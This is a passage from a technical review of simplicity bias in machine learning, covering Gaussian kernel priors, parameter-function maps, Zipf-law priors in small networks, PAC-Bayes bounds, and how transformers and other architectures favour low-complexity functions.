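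*Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning* (2025) notes that fits look almost like straight lines when λ is smaller but still large, and that people fitting Gaussian processes do not usually end up with such large values. The example still shows that the strength of a Gaussian kernel's bias depends on λ relative to the spacing of the data. The cell model describes the case where λ is small compared with that spacing.

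Parity shows a wrong bias at every λ. Take the seven-bit version with labels +1 and −1, and give the learner all but one of the 128 inputs. Let γ = exp(−1/2λ²) be the kernel value between two inputs that differ in one bit, and let y be the correct label of the missing input. The formula for f̂ then works out to

f̂ = y(1 − (1 + γ)^7).

The bracket is negative for every λ, so the learner always predicts the wrong label. A learner with no bias would be right half the time. Bengio and colleagues noticed that SVMs can similarly learn nearly the opposite of parity on unseen inputs for some training set sizes.

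In high dimensions, the Gaussian kernel also has a definite preference among smoother functions. Donhauser, Wu and Yang (2021), in *How rotational invariance of common kernels prevents generalization in high dimensions*, studied kernels that depend only on the lengths of the two inputs and the angle between them, which include the Gaussian. They let the dimension grow along with the amount of data, as m^β for some β > 0. (Their dimension is an effective one that gives little weight to directions in which the inputs barely vary.) They proved that:

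*As m grows, the average prediction converges to a polynomial of degree at most 2⌊2/β⌋, or ⌊2/β⌋ if the inputs lie on a sphere.*

If the dimension grows as the square root of m, for example, then β = 1/2, and on a sphere these kernels can learn at most a polynomial of degree 4. Even with noiseless labels, the error cannot go to zero unless the target is such a polynomial.

If each input coordinate has variance 1 and λ² = d, then λ is comparable to the typical distance between inputs, and the kernel contains the factor exp(x·x'/d). This factor expands into powers of x·x'/d. For two independent inputs, x·x'/d is of order d^(−1/2), so its jth power is of order d^(−j/2). The kernel represents high-degree polynomials through the high powers, which for large d are too small to affect predictions at new inputs.

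Donhauser and colleagues proved similar limits when the squared length scale λ² grows faster or slower than d, so changing the length scale does not remove the problem. They also fitted a kernel model to 100 noiseless examples of sin(2πx₁), with inputs drawn uniformly from the unit cube. The sine completes a full cycle across the cube, but as d grew, the fitted function along the first coordinate became a straight line.

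In this setting, the Gaussian kernel has quite a strong bias toward low-degree polynomials, which are a small and simple family of functions. A sine of one coordinate is not in that family, and the kernel cannot favour functions of a single coordinate because it treats all directions alike. Donhauser and colleagues conclude that a high-dimensional kernel method needs built-in knowledge about the target, such as the fact that only a few coordinates matter.

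Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, argue most directly that this kernel's inductive bias is not weak. They describe Gaussian processes that use it as flexible but biased toward very simple solutions. They tested one on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with d = 3,072. With random labels, the Gaussian process fitted the whole training set and scored 10.4% on new photographs, about chance. With the true labels, it fitted 72.8% of the training set and scored 54.3% on new photographs.

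They also found that the marginal likelihood on a two-class version of the task fell as they randomised more of the labels. The cell model with one example per cell predicts no change, because it gives every labelling probability 2^(−m). The prior of a Gaussian kernel on these photographs therefore favours the true labels over random ones, but not by enough to make the kernel a good classifier.

Part of the problem seems to be how the kernel measures similarity. Passing the photographs through a convolutional network with random, untrained weights before applying a Gaussian kernel raised the accuracy from 54% to 71%. The network applies the same small filters across the whole image, so its outputs depend less on the exact position of an edge or patch of colour. This changed which photographs counted as close to each other.

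Premise 1 is therefore more accurate for the Gaussian kernel if it refers to the fit between the bias and the target. The kernel's prior is nearly flat when λ is small, and when λ is larger it favours simple functions that often don't match the target.

### How kernels learn from real images

Kernel methods did well on some high-dimensional inputs, so the observation behind Appendix I, that they did poorly, is only partly true. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 28 by 28 pixels (d = 784), SVMs led with an error of 1.4% until deep networks overtook them in 2006, according to a 2012 review by Bengio and colleagues. By 2012, the best networks had reached 0.81% without using any knowledge of images and 0.27% with it. If the digits filled the 784 dimensions evenly, a learner that relied on nearby examples would have done little better than guessing.

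Spigler, Geiger and Wyart (2019), in *Asymptotic learning curves of kernel methods*, measured how fast kernel methods improve with more data. They used two-class versions of MNIST (odd against even digits) and CIFAR-10 (two groups of five classes), and averaged the results over 400 runs. They trained with a Gaussian kernel and with the Laplace kernel exp(−‖x − x'‖/λ), which gives rougher functions. When the number of training examples m was large, the error fell as a power law, m^(−β). The exponent β was about the same for both kernels and for both regression and classification.

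For comparison, the best general guarantee for a target whose slope has a fixed limit is β = 1/d. (For squared error without label noise, the exponent in Stone's setting is 2/d, which is just as small here.)

| Images | d | 1/d | Measured β | Data needed to halve the error at the measured β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.0013 | 0.4 | about 6 times as much |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.0003 | 0.1 | about 1,000 times as much |

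If the exponent were 1/d, halving the error on MNIST would take about 10^236 times as much data. The measured exponents are hundreds of times larger, so these kernels need far less data than the pixel count suggests. They still learn slowly from photographs, where each halving of the error takes a thousand times as much data.

To explain the measured exponents, Spigler and colleagues studied a case they could solve. They drew the target at random from a Gaussian process whose covariance is one kernel, placed the training inputs on a regular grid, and fitted the data with a second kernel. If the second kernel is not too sensitive to fine detail, the squared error falls as m^(−2s/d), where s is roughly the number of continuous derivatives of the target. If d were the number of pixels, the measured exponents would imply more than 150 derivatives for both sets of images, which is hard to believe.

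The formula depends on d only through the distance between neighbouring inputs, which shrinks as m^(−1/d) when the inputs fill the space. Spigler and colleagues found that in the actual images this distance shrinks as if MNIST had about 15 dimensions and CIFAR-10 about 35. With these values, the formula requires only about three derivatives for MNIST and two for CIFAR-10. The images occupy a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, so most of the empty cells in the counting argument would never contain an image. Bengio and colleagues noted in 2005 that, for nearest neighbours too, only the dimension of the surface on which the data lie matters.

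A low effective dimension does not fully remove the curse. Petrini gives the example of ImageNet, which has roughly 10 million photographs and an intrinsic dimension of around 50. Dividing each of the 50 dimensions into just two parts gives about 10^15 cells, so nearly all of them would be empty. Petrini also warns that estimates of intrinsic dimension assume the data lie on a smooth surface of fixed dimension, which no one can confirm from a finite set of images.

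Spigler and colleagues also predicted the exponents without assuming anything about smoothness. A kernel and a distribution of inputs together define an ordered list of functions, called eigenfunctions, and the target can be written as a sum of components, one for each eigenfunction. For a Gaussian kernel, the smoothest eigenfunctions generally come first. With m examples, the learner recovers roughly the first m components, so its error is about the total size of the rest. The researchers estimated the components from the images and predicted exponents of 0.36 for MNIST and 0.07 for CIFAR-10, close to the measured 0.4 and 0.1.

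On this account, a kernel learns faster when the target's main components come earlier in the kernel's list. Odd and even digits differ largely in components near the front of the list, while much of what separates the two groups of photographs is far down it. A different kernel would order the functions differently, and some kernels derived from neural networks are nearly as accurate as the networks themselves on certain tasks.

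## How networks with random weights favour simple functions

For the Gaussian kernel, we could calculate the prior from a formula. A finite network has no such formula, so a test of Premise 2 has to start with an experiment in which we draw the weights at random many times and record which function the network computes each time. The parameter-function map divides the space of weights into one region for each function f, and P(f) is the probability that randomly drawn weights fall in that region. If every region were equally probable, the network would be no better than the learner that picks at random among all the functions that fit the data.

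### Counting functions in a small network

Valle Pérez and colleagues used a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units each and one binary output. It has 2,001 parameters, and they checked that it can express almost all of the 2¹²⁸ possible functions. For each draw of the weights, they computed the output on all 128 inputs. The resulting 128-bit string identifies the function, and the share of draws that give the same string estimates P(f). With N draws, the method cannot measure probabilities below 1/N. A function that appears only once may be far rarer than 1/N, so they usually left such functions out of their plots.

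If all functions were equally probable, even 10¹⁰ draws would almost certainly never give the same function twice. The chance of a single repeat would be about 10⁻¹⁹. In the experiment, some functions came up again and again. When Valle Pérez and colleagues ranked the functions from most to least frequent, the probability of the function at rank r closely followed

P(r) = 1/(r ln N_O), with N_O = 2¹²⁸.

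This is Zipf's law, which also roughly describes word frequencies in a language. Since ln N_O is about 89, the most probable function has a probability of about 1.1% and the least probable about 3 × 10⁻⁴¹, which gives the estimated range of 39 orders of magnitude in P(f). Drawing the weights from other distributions hardly changed the curve.

Most of this range is extrapolated, because 10¹⁰ draws can measure only about the first 100 million ranks. The height of the measured curve gives the extrapolation some support. Probabilities must add up to 1, so if the law stopped at rank 10¹⁹, every probability before that rank would be about twice as high. The formula fitted the measured probabilities with no adjustable constant.

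Under Zipf's law, each tenfold range of ranks has the same total probability, here about 2.6%. Half of all draws therefore give one of the 10¹⁹ most probable functions, which are only about one in 10¹⁹ of all functions. This is a very strong bias compared with a flat prior, but no small group of functions has most of the probability.

### Why probable functions should be simple

The ranking shows that the prior is uneven, but not which functions it favours. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, had derived a general result about which outputs a map favours. For any map from inputs to outputs, let P(x) be the probability of the output x when the input is chosen at random. The derivation has three steps.

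1. A program runs the map on every possible input and lists the outputs with their probabilities. If the map is easy to describe, this program is short.
2. A standard code gives each output a code word of about 1 + log₂(1/P(x)) bits. An output with probability 1/1,024 gets about 11 bits.
3. The program and the code word together determine x, so K(x) is at most log₂(1/P(x)) plus a constant.

Rearranging gives P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x)+c), where the constant c includes the length of the program. Outputs that occur often therefore have short descriptions. For a network, the random inputs to the map are the weights, and the outputs are functions. Dingle and colleagues replaced K with an estimate K̃ and let two constants, a and b, absorb the differences:

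P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK̃(f)+b).

The constants depend on the map but not on f. The slope a is roughly log₂ N_O divided by the largest value of K̃.

The bound requires a simple, nonlinear, many-to-one map with many outputs. Its outputs also must not be mostly pseudorandom, like the digits of π, because such outputs have short descriptions that an estimate of K would miss. A network's parameter-function map seems to meet these conditions. A short program can read a list of weights, fill in the layers and evaluate the result. The program's length grows only with the logarithm of d, whereas a typical function of d bits takes 2^d bits to describe.

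For seven inputs, though, 2^d is only 128 bits, which is shorter than almost any ordinary program that evaluates a network. The constant c could then be so large that the proved bound rules out nothing. Dingle and colleagues conjectured that the bound also works outside the range where they can prove it. They found that it described the folding of RNA molecules and a model of the daily rhythm of a cell, among other systems. *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems* still describes which systems show this bias as an open question.

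One of their own examples is biased, but not towards simple outputs. They filled a 32 by 32 matrix with random entries of 1 and −1, multiplied it by random strings of 32 bits, and turned each result into a 0 or 1 according to its sign. Fewer than 0.1% of the outputs accounted for over half of the inputs, but the probable outputs were no simpler than the others. Describing this matrix takes 1,024 bits, far more than the 32 bits of an output, so the details of the matrix determine which outputs are common. When they built the matrix from one simple row, shifted by one place each time, the map did favour simple outputs. This calculation resembles a layer of a network, but here the matrix is a fixed part of the map. In a network with random weights, the matrix is the random input, so its complexity does not weaken the bound.

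The bound also does not prove that any bias exists. A map that gave all 2¹²⁸ functions the same probability could satisfy it too.

### Measuring complexity

Valle Pérez and colleagues took K̃ from Lempel-Ziv compression. The algorithm reads a function's string of 128 outputs from left to right and cuts off a new word whenever the current stretch has not occurred before. The string 0101…01 has three words: 0, then 1, then all the rest, which repeats what came earlier. A record of coin tosses keeps producing new words. The complexity is

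K̃ = log₂(n) × (number of words),

where n is the length of the string and the number of words is an average over reading it forwards and backwards. For n = 128 the factor is 7, so the string 0101…01 has complexity 21. The strings of all zeros and all ones get 7 by definition.

In a sample of 10⁸ draws, every function with high probability had low complexity, and the probabilities stayed below a curve that fell exponentially with K̃, as the bound predicts. The same pattern appeared with other complexity measures, including the number of operations in a short logical formula for the function and the share of inputs where flipping one bit changes the output.

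These measures agree only roughly. One of them, the entropy of a function, depends only on the share of inputs with output 1. It is highest when that share is one half, so by this measure 0101…01 is as complex as a random string. Valle Pérez and colleagues trained networks on target functions that all had the maximum entropy. The error still rose with the Lempel-Ziv complexity of the target, so the networks do not merely prefer functions with unequal numbers of zeros and ones. Networks also beat random guessing on some targets with the maximum Lempel-Ziv complexity, as long as the targets were not truly random. This suggests that the networks respond to some regularities that Lempel-Ziv compression does not detect.

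### Labelling real images

The seven-input network is tiny, so Valle Pérez and colleagues also tested a four-layer convolutional network on 1,000 photographs from CIFAR-10. They drew its weights 250 times, and each draw gave every photograph one of two labels. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible labellings, too many to estimate their probabilities by counting, so they calculated them from the Gaussian process that the network approaches when its layers are very wide. They checked this method against direct counting on ten images of handwritten digits, which have only 1,024 possible labellings, and the two agreed closely.

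They measured the complexity of a labelling by its critical sample ratio, the share of images that have a differently labelled image within a small distance. Here too, probable labellings were simple, with low ratios. However, the test covers only labellings that random networks produced, and these did not include the correct labels.

A second set of experiments used the correct labels and trained networks to separate the first five classes of a dataset from the last five, with 10,000 training images. Valle Pérez and colleagues calculated P(S) with the Gaussian process, put it into the PAC-Bayes bound and compared the bound with the measured error of networks trained with SGD to zero training error. The last column of the table converts each bound into the average surprise of a label in bits, where 1 bit means the prior does no better than coin tosses.

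| Dataset | Network | Measured error | Bound | Surprise per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | convolutional | 0.023 | 0.134 | 0.21 bits |
| MNIST | fully connected | 0.031 | 0.169 | 0.27 bits |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | convolutional | 0.071 | 0.175 | 0.28 bits |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | fully connected | 0.070 | 0.188 | 0.30 bits |
| CIFAR-10 | convolutional | 0.320 | 0.485 | 0.96 bits |
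| CIFAR-10 | fully connected | 0.341 | 0.518 | 1.05 bits |

For the digits, the convolutional network's prior gives the correct labels a probability of about 2⁻²¹⁰⁰, compared with 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ under a flat prior. This is direct evidence that the network's prior favours the right answers on this task. The evidence from CIFAR-10 is much weaker. The convolutional prior gives the correct labels a probability of slightly more than one half per label, and the fully connected prior slightly less. The error bound of 0.518 is worse than guessing, although the trained network's error was only 0.341.

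The bounds put the three datasets in roughly the right order of difficulty, and they rise with the measured errors as random labels replace more of the correct ones. But they depend on the variance chosen for the random weights. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that the variance of the weights after SGD training was about ten times smaller than the value they had used. With the measured variance, the bounds exceeded 50% even for correct labels.

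### Proofs that the bias exists

Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Networks Are a priori Biased Towards Boolean Functions with Low Entropy*, proved that the bias exists for the simplest network, a single unit without a threshold. The unit outputs 1 when the weighted sum of its d binary inputs is positive. Let T be the number of inputs, out of 2^d, with output 1. If the distribution of the weights stays the same when any weight changes sign, then:

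*Each value of T from 0 to 2^d − 1 has probability 2^(−d).*

The proof draws the sizes of the weights first and their signs second. When d = 2 and the sizes are p > q, two positive weights give output 1 on the inputs 10, 01 and 11, so T = 3. Weights p and −q give output 1 on 10 and 11, so T = 2. Weights −p and q give output 1 only on 01, so T = 1, and two negative weights give T = 0. The four choices of signs are equally probable and each gives a different T, so T is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3. The full proof extends this result to every d.

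An even spread over T is a strong bias towards extreme values of T, because very few functions have them. With seven binary inputs, a random unit outputs 1 on at most 12 of the 128 input patterns about 10% of the time, whereas a function drawn uniformly from all 2¹²⁸ does so with probability 8 × 10⁻²³. A function with a small T also has a short logical formula, since the formula only has to list the few input patterns with output 1.

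Mingard and colleagues also proved that, for very wide networks without thresholds, adding ReLU layers never raises the average entropy and usually lowers it. With thresholds, the result holds if their variance is large enough or the network is deep enough. As depth increases, almost all of the probability goes to the two constant functions. This is the same useless extreme as a Gaussian kernel with a very large λ, so a stronger bias towards simplicity is not always better.

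They found one exception, a single unit without a threshold whose inputs are 1 and −1 instead of 0 and 1. It gives opposite labels to opposite inputs, so T is always half of all inputs and the entropy is at its maximum. Adding layers or thresholds restores the bias.

### How the bias changes with the number of inputs

The curse of dimensionality concerns what happens as d grows, but the 2018 counting experiment used only d = 7, so it can't show whether a network's bias towards simple functions keeps up with the growing number of functions. Repeating the count at larger d won't settle this either, because even ten binary inputs allow 2¹⁰²⁴ functions.

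In *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions*, De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2018) proved that very wide ReLU networks with random weights favour simple functions when the inputs are strings of d bits. They measured simplicity by how many bits one must flip to change the network's label. For large d, the nearest string with a different label is on average at least √(d/(2π ln d)) flips away. If we flip bits in a random order instead, the number of flips needed grows in proportion to d, and in their simulations it was about d/3.

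| Number of bits d | Flips to the nearest different label | Random flips until the label changes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 1.9 | about 33 |
| 784 | about 4.3 | about 260 |
| 10,000 | about 13 | about 3,300 |
| Any d, label chosen by coin toss for each string | 1 | 2 |

A rough argument explains the numbers. In a very wide network, flipping one of the d bits changes the output by about 2/√d of its typical size. The changes from random flips partly cancel, so h flips change the output by about 2√(h/d), which is enough to reverse its sign when h is about d/4. Choosing the most effective flip each time takes fewer flips, because the changes add up instead of cancelling and the largest of d random changes is about √(2 ln d) times a typical one. The sign then reverses after about √(d/(8 ln d)) flips, close to the proved value.

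The result confirms that the bias grows with d, but it does not distinguish networks from older methods. The proof treats the network as a Gaussian process and uses only how quickly the correlation between two outputs falls as their inputs move apart. A Gaussian kernel with λ² = d has nearly the same correlations between nearby strings, so a random function from that kernel's prior is about as insensitive to bit flips. The networks' advantage on images must therefore come from something more specific than this smoothness.

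### Simple functions that random networks almost never compute

The bound on P(f) shows that a probable function must be simple, but a simple function can still be improbable, as Dingle and colleagues note. For a universal computer running random programs, a theorem of Leonid Levin shows that simple outputs must also be probable, because a random program has probability 2^(−K(x)) of being the shortest program for x. A network has no equivalent guarantee, since a short program for f need not correspond to a large region of weights.

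Parity has a very short program, but its value changes whenever a single bit is flipped. De Palma and colleagues conclude that a random network computes it with a probability that is exponentially small in d. A standard network with random weights therefore lacks the preference for short programs that would let it learn parity from few examples.

One reply is that functions far below the bound have little total probability. Most random draws of the weights give functions whose probabilities are close to the bound, at least on a logarithmic scale. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* adds that outputs far below the bound come only from unusually simple inputs. Most inputs are complex, so the total probability of these outputs is limited.

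This is a good account of what a random network usually computes, but learning needs the particular target someone has chosen to be probable. A PAC-Bayes bound is useful only if P(S) is large, and a simple target does not guarantee that. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) argues that simple targets have a comparatively large prior probability, but parity shows that this needs checking for each kind of target. The MNIST figures above show that P(S) is large enough on that dataset, while the result on CIFAR-10 is marginal.

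Another reply is to choose a better measure of simplicity. *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (Mingard, 2025) studies networks with discrete weights that correspond exactly to logical formulas of one type. Each formula is a list of conditions joined by "or", and each condition is a set of input bits joined by "and". The prior of these networks exponentially favours functions with short formulas of this type. "The first and second bits are 1" needs one condition. The parity of seven bits needs 64, one for each seven-bit string with an odd number of ones, so parity is complex by this measure and its low probability is expected.

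This makes the bias more precise, but it also narrows the meaning of "simple" from having a short program to having a short description in a language that suits the network. Premise 4, that the functions people want to learn are simple, must then hold in this narrower sense too.

In the same networks, the shortest formula corresponds to the smallest total size of the weights. Training often includes a penalty on large weights, and *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that minimising weight size acts as a very strong prior for functions with short programs. That would bring networks closer to a two-way link between simplicity and probability. But this preference comes from the penalty, so the result does not show that random weights alone favour every simple function.

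### The choice of architecture

In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) argued that networks as such have no built-in preference for simplicity. They drew random weights for many kinds of network with two inputs, evaluated each network on a grid of points and treated the result as a grey-scale image. They measured the image's complexity by its average frequency (how quickly it varies), the order of the polynomials needed to describe it, and its Lempel-Ziv complexity. The three measures largely agreed.

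With ReLU units, almost every random network gave a smooth, simple image, whatever its depth and the size of its weights. With tanh, sine or Gaussian activations (the nonlinear operations inside each unit), deeper networks and larger weights gave far more complex functions. The difference arises partly because doubling the input to a ReLU unit only doubles its output, so scaling up the weights and thresholds adds no bends to the function, whereas a tanh unit levels off for large inputs, so large weights turn a gentle slope into a sharp step.

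Other parts of a network also mattered:

- Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, pushed every type of network towards simple functions.
- Layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside the network, removed the effect of large weights.
- Multiplying internal values with each other, as many modern networks do, made functions more complex.
- The width of the layers made no difference.

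Teney and colleagues also built a network with no bias toward any frequency by making its weights the coefficients of a sum of sine waves. With random weights, it produced images that looked like white noise. SGD could train this network like any other, but they found it practically useless because it had no bias.

The preferences persisted after training. In one task, the inputs were lists of whole numbers, and the label depended on the remainder after dividing their sum by M. Smaller values of M made the label change more often as the sum grew. ReLU networks fitted the training data for all three values of M but generalised only for the largest, M = 10. Some networks with other activations learned the task for all three values, but only when the researchers scaled up the activations' inputs to favour more complex functions. The best scale was larger for smaller M. A preference for simple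 functions therefore hurts generalisation when the target is complex in the same sense.

A different experiment paired each handwritten digit with a band of colour that also predicted the label. Networks with the strongest preference for simple functions relied on the colour and largely ignored the digit. Those with a medium preference learned the digit best.

These results limit Premise 2 to certain architectures, but they do not refute the explanation. ReLU and similar activations, residual connections and layer normalisation are all standard in modern networks, and Teney and colleagues suggest that researchers settled on them partly because their bias suits real data. If so, Premise 2 describes networks that researchers chose through long trial and error. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) calls the bias very effective on average but shows that the best activation varies from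 task to task. Because Premise 2 depends on the architecture, it needs separate evidence for each new one.

### Transformers

Current language models are transformers, which process a sequence of symbols by repeatedly taking weighted averages over all positions, an operation called attention. Teney and colleagues drew random weights for GPT-2, an early language model, and had each untrained copy generate 100 symbols. The 1,000 sequences they generated were much more repetitive than random text. Switching the activation function to ReLU lowered the complexity of the output, and switching to tanh or sine raised it, roughly as in the simpler networks.

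The most detailed mathematical result comes from Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*. They studied transformers that read a string of d bits and answer yes or no by at least a fixed margin. The sensitivity of a string is the number of single-bit flips that change the answer. Attention averages over d positions, so one flipped bit usually changes the result by only about 1/d. Layer normalisation can magnify this change, because it divides by a number that may be very small, but with random weights it rarely magnifies it enough. They proved that:

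*With probability 1, a transformer with random weights has, for every sufficiently large d, at least d^((W−1)/(2L) − 5) strings of sensitivity zero, where W is its width and L its number of layers.*

With W = 768 and L = 12, that is about d²⁷ strings. The guarantee is modest, since d²⁷ is a vanishing share of the 2^d strings. In the paper's experiments with four ways of drawing the weights, the skew towards low sensitivity was much stronger than the theorem guarantees, and it persisted after training. A function drawn uniformly at random has at least one string of sensitivity zero only about 63% of the time.

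The theorem rules out any function for which every string has a sensitivity of at least 1. Parity is one such function, and so is the very simple function that returns the first bit. For long enough inputs, the set of weights that compute the first-bit function has probability zero, so a simple function is not guaranteed to be probable in transformers either.

The results for trained transformers are less clear-cut. The transformers failed to learn parity but reliably learned to report whether a string had more ones than zeros, a function for which a huge number of strings have sensitivity zero. They also learned to return the first bit of moderately long strings, which are too short for the theorem to apply. Kövér and colleagues therefore expect transformers to fail on that function only for very long inputs.

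Transformers also seem to have a stronger bias towards simple functions than some other networks. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) cites a comparison in which their bias was stronger than that of LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a sequence one symbol at a time. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) reports that researchers have built datasets with noisy labels, based on functions of only a few bits, that transformers fail to learn because this bias is so extreme.

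## How strong the preference for simplicity must be

A network can favour simple functions and still generalise badly, because complex functions are far more numerous. Generalisation depends on whether the probability of a single function falls with complexity as fast as the number of functions grows.

### Why the number of functions matters

A description of K bits can take 2^K forms, so about 2^K functions have complexity K. Suppose a prior gives each of them a probability proportional to 2^(−αK), where α measures the strength of the bias. The total probability of all functions with complexity K is then

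P(K) ∝ 2^K × 2^(−αK) = 2^((1−α)K).

If α = 1, the two factors cancel and every level of complexity has the same total probability. If α is below 1, the total grows exponentially with K, even though each complex function is less probable than each simple one. If α is above 1, nearly all the probability goes to the simplest functions. With seven binary inputs, K goes up to about 128, which gives these figures:

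| α | Probability of the simplest function relative to the most complex | Probability that a draw is within 10 bits of the maximum complexity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | equal | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 2 × 10^19 times as high | 97% |
| 0.9 | 5 × 10^34 times as high | 50% |
| 1 | 3 × 10^38 times as high | 8% |

The Zipf's law that Valle Pérez and colleagues measured in 2018 corresponds to α = 1. Functions of complexity K occupy roughly the ranks from 2^K to 2^(K+1), and under Zipf's law each range over which the rank doubles has the same total probability.

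A rough calculation shows what α means for the number of examples. A function unrelated to the target fits m two-label examples by luck with probability 2^(−m). With d binary inputs, the maximum complexity is about 2^d, so for α below 1 the unrelated functions that survive have a total weight of about 2^((1−α)2^d − m). A target of complexity K_t has weight 2^(−αK_t). The target outweighs the unrelated functions when

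m > αK_t + (1−α)2^d.

For α = 1, the condition becomes m > K_t + d, so a target of 100 bits with d = 20 takes about 120 examples. With α = 0.9 it takes about 105,000, and raising d to 30 increases that to about 107 million. For any fixed α below 1, the number of examples needed therefore grows exponentially with dimension. The curse disappears for simple targets only if the bias fully cancels the growth in the number of functions.

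### Weakening the bias

In their paper on an inbuilt Occam's razor, Mingard and colleagues tested this idea by varying the strength of a network's bias towards simplicity and measuring how well it generalised. They used tanh networks because changing the spread of a ReLU network's initial weights barely alters its prior. The networks had seven binary inputs and ten layers of 40 units. The initial weights were drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ_w divided by the square root of the layer's width, and σ_w was raised from 1 to 8.

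When σ_w is above 1, small differences between two inputs tend to grow from layer to layer. Physicists call this the chaotic regime. Mingard, Rees and colleagues show in the paper's *Supplementary Information* that as the network becomes infinitely wide and deep and σ_w grows without limit, its outputs at different inputs become uncorrelated, and every labelling of m inputs has prior probability 2^(−m). A Gaussian kernel with one example per cell has the same flat prior. Raising σ_w to 8 moves the network part of the way toward this prior.

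At σ_w = 1, the prior closely matched that of a ReLU network, and P(K) was nearly flat. At σ_w = 8, no function came up more than once in 10⁸ draws. Extrapolating from the draws gave an estimate that the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. If the prior followed 2^(−αK) exactly, α would be about 0.65, and the most complex functions together would be about 2⁴⁵ times as probable as the simplest.

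The researchers trained both networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no training errors, then tested them on the other 64. They repeated this from 1,000 random starting points for each target. On simple targets, the network with σ_w = 8 made many more errors than the one with σ_w = 1, so gradient descent did not make up for its weaker simplicity prior. On very complex targets, both did poorly. The functions that the σ_w = 1 network found most often were typically simpler than the target, while those of the σ_w = 8 network were typically more complex.

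Since σ_w also affects how training proceeds, the comparison needs a control. ReLU networks provide one because their prior does not change with σ_w. When trained with the cross-entropy loss, the usual choice for classification, they generalised well even at large σ_w, as expected from their unchanged prior. With a squared-error loss, however, they generalised worse at large σ_w. Mingard and colleagues attribute this to the large initial weights, which lead training to solutions whose decision boundaries pass close to the training examples. The prior therefore does not explain every effect of σ_w, and the cross-entropy results are better evidence for the prior's role.

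Lowering σ_w below 1 made little difference to the prior or to the error. Mingard and colleagues could weaken the simplicity bias but not strengthen it much, so their experiments don't show what happens when α is well above 1.

### Removing the complex functions

Another way to test the role of complex functions is to exclude them. Mingard and colleagues trained on 100 of the 128 inputs, which leaves 2²⁸ (about 268 million) functions that fit the training data, few enough to examine each one. They discarded every function whose Lempel-Ziv complexity exceeded a cap and let an unbiased learner choose at random among the rest.

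If the cap was below the target's complexity, the learner usually could not fit the training data. Its error was lowest when the cap equalled the target's complexity and rose linearly as the cap increased above that. For the σ_w = 1 network, raising the cap above the target's complexity hardly changed the error, because the network rarely found the complex functions that the higher cap allowed. In 10,000 samples, it found no function with a complexity above about 70, and the σ_w = 8 network found none below about 70. The σ_w = 8 network's error could be as large as the unbiased learner's.

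The straight line agrees with a standard guarantee. If a learner chooses from a fixed set of H functions and finds one that fits all m examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ

ε ≤ [ln H + ln(1/δ)] / m.

A cap of K bits allows about 2^K functions, so ln H is about 0.69K and the bound grows linearly with K. With m = 100 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 25% for a cap of 30 bits and 46% for a cap of 60.

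This guarantee depends on the number of functions, not on whether they are simple. A fixed list of 2³⁰ very complex functions would have the same bound as a 30-bit cap on complexity, provided one of them fitted the data. Mingard and colleagues make this point. Limiting complexity is a convenient way to shorten the list, and it helps only if the shorter list still contains a function close to the target.

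Classical learning theory proves that a learner restricted to a small enough class of functions will perform about as well on new data as on its training data. Recent explanations of deep learning appeal instead to the simplicity of the individual function that the network finds. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) argue in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that no theorem connects this simplicity to generalisation, so these explanations rely on an unstated assumption about the data.

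A theorem extends the bound above to a prior P over functions by replacing ln H with ln(1/P(f)). A function that had a high prior probability and fits the data is therefore likely to have a low error. This also holds for any other prior chosen before seeing the data, including one that favours a few complicated functions. The 2^(−K) prior explains why a network can learn simple targets from few examples, but the claim that real targets are simple needs separate evidence.

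### Predicting what training finds

Mingard and colleagues also tried to predict the complexity of the functions that trained networks compute, using only the prior and the data. Bayes' rule weights each function's prior probability by its likelihood, the chance that the function fits the training set. Averaged over random training sets of size m, the likelihood of a function with error ε is about (1 − ε)^m, so a function that is wrong on a tenth of the inputs has about a 0.1% chance of fitting 64 random examples.

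Grouping the functions by complexity gives

P(K | S) ∝ P(K) × ⟨(1 − ε)^m⟩,

where the brackets denote an average over the five functions of complexity K that are closest to the target. P(K) depends only on the network, and the average depends only on the data. Larger training sets concentrate the likelihood around the target's complexity, while a prior dominated by complex functions pulls the result upwards.

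The researchers compared these predictions with the results of 1,000 training runs for each of three targets and several training set sizes. The predicted distributions looked much like the measured ones for both networks. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are identical, averaged about 0.27 between prediction and measurement, compared with 2.26 between the two trained networks.

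One of the journal's referees asked for a statistical test showing no significant difference between the predicted and measured distributions, but the test found that their averages differed significantly in nearly every case. The formula therefore describes the main pattern but is not exact. There is also no theoretical justification for using only five functions per level, although using one or fifty gave similar results.

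### More inputs, and real images

With seven binary inputs, a training set of 64 examples covers half of all possible inputs. The curse of dimensionality concerns training sets that cover only a tiny fraction of them, so Mingard and colleagues added an experiment with 128 binary inputs. They trained ten-layer networks of width 256 on 1,024, 4,096 or 16,384 of the 2¹²⁸ possible inputs.

Networks with σ_w of 1 or 2 learned to return the first input bit. Networks with a larger σ_w also began to learn it when given enough data. None could learn the parity of all 128 bits or a random function. The first-bit result is encouraging, since learners based on local similarity make slow progress on targets that depend on one coordinate. But P(K) could not be measured at this size, so the experiment doesn't show that the cancellation between 2^(−K) and 2^K still holds when d is large.

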